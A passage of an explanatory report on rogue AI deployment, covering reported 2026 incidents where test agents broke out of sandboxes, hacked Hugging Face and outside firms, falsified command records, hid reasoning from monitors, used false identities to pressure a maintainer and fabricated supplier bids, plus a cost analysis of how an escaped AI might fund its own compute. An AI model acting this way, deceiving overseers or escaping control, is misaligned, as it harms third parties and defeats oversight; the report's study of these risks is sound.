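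METR has reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered the part on rogue deployment, but worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which no company could do with the May report, but it redacted nothing. METR had far more access to the company's data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but that review covered the automation of AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

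### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in late November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that internal tests had shown them to be difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

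The article's many sources make it hard to dismiss as one employee's grievance, but they are anonymous, and the article gives no measurements to compare with METR's. A model can also be hard to contain in a test without having started a rogue deployment, let alone one that could survive a search. The most relevant detail is that, according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their written reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If this is common, it weakens METR's most reassuring finding from the spring.

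An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop outsiders from misusing them but would not prevent a rogue deployment, which needs only internal access. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Restricting models to internal use could increase the danger if staff gave them more of the company's research to do.

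Outsiders would also have fewer chances to examine a model that never reached the public. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper, proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. They would continuously check how the company monitors its internal agents, what permissions the agents have and how well aligned the models are, and would publish detailed findings at least every three months. The heads of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting such evaluators, but US law does little to support that commitment. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an August policy analysis, notes that no federal rule requires developers to report on their internal models or on incidents involving them.

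## Would an AI system try to escape, and has any done so?

No publicly known AI system has copied its own weights out of its developer's control on its own initiative. But in 2026, models being tested broke into real computer systems that nobody had asked them to touch. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether AI systems would try to escape, a concern that previously rested on a theoretical argument and a few staged experiments.

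### Why many goals favour staying switched on

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea, which is now called instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody programmed it to value its own existence. Omohundro applied the same reasoning to copying, because a system with copies in distant places can survive the loss of any one of them.

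How much this matters depends on how long the goal lasts. A copy is worth making only if:

increase in the chance of success × value of success > cost of making the copy

Suppose an agent has a one-hour task and a 0.1% chance of being shut down during that hour. A copy would raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, and making one could take most of the hour. Now suppose an agent's goal has no end date and it has a 5% chance of being shut down each month. It has only a 29% chance of still running after two years, so a copy elsewhere could be very valuable. The argument is strongest for long-running agents with open-ended aims, and barely applies to a chatbot answering a question.

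Critics object that trained models need not have goals of this kind. Developers train a language model to predict text and then reward it for completing many separate tasks. The model may end up with a collection of habits that vary with its instructions, and no lasting aim that survival would help it achieve. Training can also discourage self-protection directly. Omohundro allowed for this by defining a drive as a tendency that is present unless designers specifically counteract it.

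Russell and his collaborators showed that a machine's uncertainty about what people want can remove its reason to resist shutdown. Let U be the value of the machine's plan to a person who will switch the machine off if the plan is bad. If the machine leaves the decision to that person, the expected value is:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

For example, suppose a plan has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10. Going ahead regardless is worth 2 on average, but leaving the off switch alone is worth 6, because the person will block the plan when it is bad. This reasoning holds only if the person judges correctly and the machine is trying to achieve what the person values. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a trained model will try to do that.

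The objection about unstable goals is a good reason to doubt that every capable model will try to survive. It is less reassuring about agents that work on one task for days, because shutdown partway through would keep an agent from achieving its goal even if that goal lasted only as long as the task.

### Staged threats

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an early experiment in December 2024. The researchers gave each model a goal, then let it find documents saying that its developers were about to replace it with a model that had a different goal. They also gave it access to files that appeared to be its own weights. Some models tried to copy the files to another server, though OpenAI's o1 did so in only about 2% of such runs. Nobody had told the models to copy anything, so they had come up with copying as a response to the threat of replacement themselves. But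 the files were fake, and the researchers had designed the test so that copying was an obvious next step.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested 21 models on more ordinary work, running simulated computer services under pressures such as changing demand or a threat of termination. The researchers scored replication risk by how often and how far a model started more copies than the job required, and they treated 0.5 as the safety limit. More than half of the models exceeded it. That is a failure of control, but an over-cautious engineer might also start too many copies to keep a service running. The result is much weaker evidence that a model would take its weights somewhere its developer couldn't reach.

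The February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added a replication scenario with limited resources and persistent threats of termination. Testing with such threats helps show whether a model will ever replicate to survive, but it provides little evidence of how often the model would do so in normal use, where agents seldom receive threats of deletion.

Instructions, role-play and awareness of being tested can all distort these experiments. A model may take a strongly worded goal as permission to ignore everything else. If it was trained on many stories about escaping machines, it may also treat the experiment as one of those stories and play along. Both effects would make the model behave worse than it ordinarily does. A model that recognises a safety test may instead behave better than usual. Researchers usually don't know which distortion is larger, so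 they can't simply adjust the results to correct for them.

Small tests can miss rare escape attempts. If one run in 10,000 led to an attempt, a test with 100 runs would almost certainly find none, but 30,000 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Developers now start tens of thousands of agents in a single experiment.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a very large number of agents with ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve hidden text called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents separate from one another. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that agents had reached the internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts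 AI models and datasets. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasons. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had turned an internal software store into a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained this model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities.

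Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents found a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would check how they had obtained the flag. They then spent days trying to study, deceive or tamper with that software. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted the flags at once and received full marks.

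This changes OpenAI's first explanation for the attack, that the agents were after the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring software, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 more broadly in shared infrastructure or login credentials, while 21 wanted to help other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

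Survival seems to have mattered little to these agents. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help others. One went ahead after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath".

Other behaviour fits the theory of instrumental goals better. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Agents nearing the end of their runs also passed their notes to others, so the project outlasted the agents that had started it. This weakens the objection that models lack stable goals, because the agents used the message board to maintain a shared aim across their limited runs.

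The agents developed ways to falsify the records of their own commands, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these entries were small tests. The agents' written reasoning was nearly always about deceiving automated checks, and only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. This is only slightly reassuring, because people would rely on the same records in an investigation. A few agents refused to join the attack on ethical grounds, but none tried to alert a human.

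The agents did not take their weights with them, although their access was still growing. On 19 July, they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The same day, a security alert led the company to investigate. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family except for one version, which it found and shut down six days later.

The investigation has important limits. Wijk and colleagues studied events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

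### Four cases at Anthropic

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found three incidents, then a fourth in a further search. No model had broken out of a sandbox, because the test environment was misconfigured and already online, although the instructions said it was not.

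In the mildest case, an internal research model broke into accounts belonging to an unrelated organisation, then stopped when it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually carried on, so the outcome may have been lucky. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. It correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to find a way to abort its task.

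Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Publishing the package had required an account, which required an email address, which appeared to require a phone number. The number would cost money, so the model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials before finding a free way to get an email address. This is a clear example of an agent seeking resources because its task seemed to require them, and nothing in the incident suggests that it sought money for any other purpose.

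The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said the system was real after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. It calls the willingness to continue despite possible harm "recklessness".

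In further reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention this possibility but did not significantly change its actions. Telling the model unambiguously that it was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. The model's own recent actions seem to have made it more likely to continue.

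Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempts to conceal evidence. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated, but it later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to a model's statement that it is only trying to finish a task.

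Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, had described milder versions of this behaviour. Mythos Preview had searched recklessly for user credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for price-fixing in a business test. These findings did not lead Anthropic to expect anything as serious as the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic has since recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so how they would behave in a real system remains uncertain.

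### Real people in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access open in its own hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in late July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, but some extended the exercise to people and services that had nothing to do with it.

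In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It created several false identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent also left instructions and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and some later agents used them.

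This is the clearest 2026 case of a model deceiving people to hide what it was doing. AISI concluded that the agent did it to complete its task. An error in some runs made the intended solution seem unavailable, but the agent also behaved this way in runs without the error. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) says the model used outside accounts and services while trying to find a way into the simulated network, and that the more dangerous of the two attempts failed.

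It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 took the people for characters in a test. When AISI published its report, its analysis had produced mixed results, and it could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. In Anthropic's reruns of the other incident, hints that the internet was real did not significantly change what Mythos 5 did, but an unambiguous statement that it was real stopped the original upload. Belief in a simulation may therefore be only part of the explanation.

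### Other reported cases

OpenAI described a separate test in which one of its models, much like Opus 4.7, attacked a real website that happened to share a fictional target's name. Irregular, the security company that had built Anthropic's tests, ran this one too. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

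The developers of ROME, a model for agents linked to Alibaba, reported in a technical paper that it had diverted GPUs to mining cryptocurrency during training. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer, and it had not been instructed to do either. The developers traced the activity after security alerts from their cloud provider, Alibaba Cloud. Their report is first-hand, and the behaviour it describes is closer to resource-gathering than that in most of the other incidents. But it does not establish that the model had any plan for the money. The developers regarded the behaviour as a side effect of rewarding an agent for using tools.

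The table sets out the incidents for which detailed accounts exist.

| Case | Boundary crossed | What it was pursuing | Concealment | Copied its weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents | Sandbox, OpenAI's network and Hugging Face | A pass on hacking tasks | Falsified records, mainly to deceive a scorer | No |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside systems | A flag in a hacking exercise | None found | No |
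| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's system | A flag in a hacking exercise | None found | No |
| Anthropic's internal model | Unrelated accounts | A flag in a hacking exercise | None found | No |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | A public software repository and a company's database | A flag in a hacking exercise | None found | No |
| Claude Mythos 5, AISI's test | A real software project and its maintainers | A flag in a hacking exercise | False identities and edited activity | No |

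These were all hacking tests in which the agents were told to break into something and their developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave in an office. After the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT. This shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on software and wording that someone else could change.

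### Agents that got in each other's way

Agents can also become destructive when their task doesn't involve hacking. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a study that Anthropic published in August. Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one piece of software and assigned each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers left them to work for four hours.

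Agents from every model tested concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down rival programs and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Some of the code copied itself, but it was an ordinary small program and did not copy a model's weights. In some runs one agent won by locking out the rest, and in others an agent gave up.

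The agents had no instructions to protect themselves, but their tasks conflicted, so each could finish only if the others stopped. This is a small-scale case of the instrumental argument. The conflict could also lead to cooperation. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, often after agents realised that their instructions were contradictory, whereas Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 more often ended the conflict by force or failed to resolve it. But SecurityWeek reports that the most advanced models often locked their rivals out before negotiating, which makes the 98% truce rate less reassuring.

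### Recklessness or a wish for freedom?

The 2026 incidents are much better evidence that agents recklessly pursue tasks than that they want freedom. The agents' actions were generally aimed at getting a flag or a score, for themselves or for another agent. Impossible tasks and mistaken beliefs about scoring made the behaviour worse, which would be odd if the agents had been trying to escape. Agents that had reached the internet and powerful cloud systems used them to continue the test, and some gave up their own runs to help with it. METR's wider collection of cheating cases from the spring supports the same conclusion.

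Much of the evidence about motives comes from what the models wrote, and models do not always write down everything that affects their behaviour. Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal activity gave weak signs that some of Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when told that its operators would not read the answer (27% against 13%). Both results are reasons to trust the models' own explanations less, though neither is evidence of a hidden plan to escape. A model with such a plan might also have no reason to reveal it during a hacking test.

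Recklessness is also dangerous. An agent that will deceive a stranger to obtain a flag might copy itself if its task seemed to require a copy. It would only need to treat shutdown as another obstacle, even if it did not value freedom. The risk should be highest when the task is long, success seems impossible by permitted means and the agent has access to its weights. Developers can reduce the risk by giving agents a way to report that a task is broken, repeating the limits of the task and stopping runs early. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task cannot be done. These measures would be less effective against a model that had a lasting aim of its own and behaved well until it had a chance to act.

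Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, thinks the trend in agents' behavior matters more than what it is called. Cotra (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that another jump in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness as large as the one since early 2026 could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. Cotra expected agents to be capable of this within about six months. A reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, since a system trying very hard to complete a task could find communication and concealment useful. The two views are compatible because Cotra's forecast does not require agents to value survival for its own sake. A shared project that outlasts individual runs could also give them a reason to avoid shutdown.

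An agent that kept protecting its access after its task ended would be much stronger evidence of a lasting aim. None of the detailed accounts from 2026 describes such an agent. The OpenAI agents came closest by leaving notes and tools for others to use after their own runs ended.

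## Could an AI system pay for its own upkeep?

An AI system has to earn at least as much as it spends, unless a sponsor, a donor or the unwitting owner of a hijacked computer covers the cost of its machines.

### The break-even budget

The condition for staying in operation is an ordinary business budget:

income ≥ machines + fees + losses

An AI system would pay fees to freelance platforms and payment companies. It could also lose money to refunds, unpaid invoices, bad purchases, and prepaid rent forfeited when a provider closes its account. If it rents its own accelerators, they are likely to be its largest expense.

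Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, an article on the website of a company that sells such rentals, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour for one H100 and a market median near $3.39. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for a trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter. A month has about 730 hours, so the rent comes to:

8 × $3.39 × 730 ≈ $19,800 a month

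That is nearly $240,000 a year. The total depends heavily on the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the March 2026 price at $2.35 per H100-hour for customers who commit to a full year, or about $13,700 a month for eight. It also reports that short-term capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. In its *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026* (2026), Jarvislabs advertises its own H100s at $3.49 an hour, close to the median. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists a prepaid eight-H100 machine from Amazon's cloud at $47.757 an hour, or about $34,900 a month. A new customer with no business history would probably pay nearer the median than the lowest price.

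Suppose a freelance platform takes 10% of what the copy earns and clients later reverse payments worth another 5%. The copy keeps 85 cents of each dollar, so it must earn about $23,300 a month to cover $19,800 in rent.

To grow, a copy needs a surplus on top of that. At an income of $25,000 a month, it would have $1,450 left over and would take almost 14 months to save the first month's rent on a second machine. At $30,000, it would take three and a half months. If providers closed the accounts of 10% of these copies each month, a group earning $25,000 each would shrink, because their combined surplus would pay for only about 7% more machines a month. A group earning $30,000 each could add 29% a month and would grow, so a fairly small difference in income would determine whether the system spreads or dies out.

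Smaller models cost much less to run. A 27-billion-parameter model on one H100 costs about $2,500 a month at the same GPU price, though it will be less able to earn money. An agent that buys inference through an API pays only for what it uses, but the company selling the inference can cut it off.

### Shops and cafés run by agents

The best-known tests of whether an agent can earn money come from Andon Labs, a company that studies agents by letting them run real businesses. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system.

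The first phase lost money. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It turned down an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not send real emails.

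Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks in the second phase. The agent could now always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London. A second agent, acting as chief executive, set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and a minimum margin of 50%. Meeting both would have produced a gross profit of about $2,500 a month, roughly the rent on a single H100.

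People still made some important decisions. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper no payment interface, so that it had to check with a human before each purchase. Staff stopped an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 American law, and corrected the agent when it tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. They also had to restore the chief executive after the shopkeeper believed a false claim about a vote and announced that an employee had won the job. Futurism reported that in a separate trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

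Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity, internet access, outdoor-seating permits and accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes two deals that were more promising. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

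The café made over $4,000 in its first 14 days, but sales then slowed. By May, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports, it had taken in more than $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. Much of that money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the low balance alone is weak evidence of whether the café could eventually support itself. Better evidence comes from November, when Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue, even before counting rent, wages or coffee.

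Andon Labs also opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners supplied $100,000 and a three-year lease. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a local reporter's visit, described a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. Humans also helped manage the shop. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed and carried out the decision.

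| Business | What people supplied or decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Premises, wholesale supply and restocking | Lost money |
| Office shops, second phase | Approval of purchases, restocking and rescue from bad deals | Few loss-making weeks |
| Stockholm café | Over $21,000, a lease and the baristas' work | Still unprofitable in November 2026 |
| San Francisco shop | $100,000, a lease, staff and review of a dismissal | Losing money in September 2026 |

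These businesses are an imperfect guide to what an escaped system could earn. Cafés and shops are hard for people to run profitably too, and a system with no body would have little reason to choose one. In the office shops, some customers tried to trick the agent. But many people visited the café because an AI ran it, and a system trying to avoid notice could not advertise that.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an arrangement closer to self-support. Agents ran seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, made all the business decisions, and could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking. The fee made human help one of the agents' expenses, which a test of self-support should include. Andon Labs still owned the business and could close it.

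### A year in simulation

Simulation lets researchers repeat a business many times without handling real goods. In Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest, sets prices, pays daily fees and copes with late deliveries. Each run is scored by the money left at the end, and Epoch AI explains that the main score is the average over five runs.

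In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record by turning $500 into an average of $11,181.87, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. That is a gain of about $890 a month, so paying for eight H100s would take more than 22 equally successful businesses. One set of accelerators could probably run that many agents at once, since a vending machine does not need constant attention, but finding real customers for 22 businesses would be harder.

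Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the simulated year, so the record is less than a fifth of that. Even $63,000 would cover only about a quarter of a year's rent on eight H100s.

Opus 5 made less money when it had competitors. In one round of a competitive version, in which several models traded in the same place, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. All three finished far below Opus 5's average when it was alone, though one round isn't enough to determine how much competition reduces income.

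The agent's methods could also affect its costs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while making its record profit. In a simulation, this can raise the score without later losses, but a real supplier who discovered the deception might stop selling to the agent or sue the company behind it.

### What freelance clients would accept

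Freelance work is a more plausible source of income for a system without physical premises, because the system can receive jobs and deliver results over the internet. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on real projects that professionals had already completed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, including architectural plans, animations, audio and data analysis. The average project cost $632.60 and took a person 28.9 hours, but half cost $200 or less. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

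The best agent met that standard on only 2.5% of projects when Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the projects (ifeng, *AI打工大排行*, 2026). Better models and better harnesses both contributed to the rise. Newer models have appeared since, so the best rate is probably higher now.

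If success does not depend on a project's price, the average payment per attempt is:

0.158 × $632.60 ≈ $100

Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. An agent that always spent the full amount would lose $50 per attempt. Fable 5 probably spent less on average, because the researchers set the limit high enough for most projects to finish within it.

Income could be lower too, since the projects agents complete may be the cheaper ones. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the leading agent of October 2025 would have earned $1,720 in total. It completed six projects, or 2.5% of those it attempted, worth an average of $287 each. If Fable 5's successful projects paid the same on average, it would earn about $45 per attempt.

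The 2025 agent still appears profitable. Its $1,720 averages about $7 per attempt over 240 attempts, while Neurohive puts the average cost of running AI on a project at $2.34. An agent that almost always fails can cover its computing costs if each attempt is cheap and failure carries no penalty. But real clients would not give it 240 chances on those terms. After a few dozen useless deliveries, its ratings would put off new clients, and the platform might close its account.

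An agent could protect its reputation by delivering only its good work, but only if it could tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved only 6.25%. Even if the judge had caught every acceptable project, about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it approved would have been below standard, as would more than half of those by Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that did not match it.

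If an agent rents its own machines, the number of accepted jobs it needs is more useful to know than the average payment per attempt. The table uses $3.39 per H100-hour and leaves out fees and losses. The largest model needs three servers with eight chips each.

| Model | H100s | Monthly rent | Jobs needed at $632.60 | Jobs needed at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 1 | $2,500 | 4 | 13 |
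| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | $4,900 | 8 | 25 |
| 1 trillion parameters, compressed | 8 | $19,800 | 32 | 99 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, compressed | 24 | $59,400 | 94 | 297 |

There is no good evidence that a small model could complete even four jobs a month, though that modest target makes small models look like the most plausible candidates for self-support. The July results all come from closed models that an outsider can't copy onto an H100. At Fable 5's success rate, 32 accepted jobs would take about 200 attempts, and a weaker open-weight model would need more.

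The index may also understate what an agent could earn. The agent could choose jobs that suit it, such as the coding work that current models finish in minutes, and some clients would accept worse work at a lower price. However, the index supplies the projects, so it doesn't measure whether an agent can find clients, answer their questions and persuade them to pay. It also excludes categories of work that depend on contact with the client, such as tutoring.

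### Competing with the same model

An escaped system would also have to compete with lawful sellers of the same abilities. A client who wants a translation from an open-weight model can get it from a cloud company, or from a freelancer who uses the model, without dealing with a seller whose identity is uncertain. To win the job, the escaped system would have to charge less or offer something the others don't.

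An escaped AI would probably have higher costs per token than a company with many customers. If eight H100s together cost $27.12 an hour and produce 50 tokens a second for one conversation, they produce 180,000 tokens an hour, at about $150 per million. If a company could serve 100 conversations at once on the same machine without slowing any of them down, its cost would fall to about $1.50 per million. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a busy provider can charge a price at which someone with a half-empty server would lose money. The escaped AI could fill its own server by running 100 agents, if it found work for all of them.

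Freelance markets are becoming less favourable to a newcomer with ordinary AI skills. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, researchers at UCLA, studied more than two million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand had fallen by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. They also found that profiles, education and past ratings had become worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate had become a better one. This might help an unknown seller with low prices, but it would also help other sellers with low prices.

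The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026) reports that the number of entry-level Upwork projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. In the first quarter, contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90%, but average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. But 虎嗅网 adds that clients ask for expert experience in nearly half of the AI-related IT projects, which an agent without a verifiable past could not honestly claim.

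An AI agent could pay for its upkeep by selling services for more than the computing costs. People already pay such a markup for many services, often because they don't know which model would do the job or would rather pay someone else to operate it. Many human freelancers now live on this markup. The agent would need no wage, but neither would a lawful company's agent doing the same job.

A stolen closed model would have a better chance of paying for itself than an open-weight one. Its developer charges enough to help pay for research and training, whereas a thief or an escaped copy would pay only to run it. Until open-weight models caught up, either could charge less than the developer for an ability that no open model matched. But an unusually capable service with no known supplier would attract the developer's attention.

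The competition argument is therefore a good reason to expect thin profits, especially from open-weight models, but it does not rule out breaking even. A system can survive for a long time on a small margin, but it would struggle to pay for the machines needed to run thousands of copies.

Threat assessments, including METR's 2024 work on rogue replication, also raise the possibility that an AI system could earn money through crime. Anthropic noted in its first Project Vend report that people might use business-running agents to finance harmful activities, and that more autonomous systems might seek resources without human oversight. The competition argument applies less to crime, because lawful sellers refuse such work. But victims would complain, and banks and police would have a reason to trace the money.

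### Holding money and paying bills

Earnings are useful only if the system can receive and spend them. A bank account must belong to a person or organisation that the law recognises. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify the beneficial owners of a company that opens an account. The stalled cloud rule would have required similar checks by cloud providers. The system can use somebody else's account, but the account holder can close it and the bank can freeze it.

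The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to form contracts even if no person reviews the terms. The contract binds the person or company using the program. If there is no such person or company, the supplier has nobody to sue, so a careful supplier would demand payment in advance or refuse the deal.

In 2025 technology companies began building payment systems for agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol attaches a signed record of what the user has authorised, so a shop can check whether an agent has permission to buy something. Visa and Mastercard developed ways for agents to pay with a cardholder's card. These systems solve a practical problem that Project Vend avoided by keeping a human in the purchasing process. They also tie each payment to a customer who can cancel the permission and a card issuer that can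 block the transaction.

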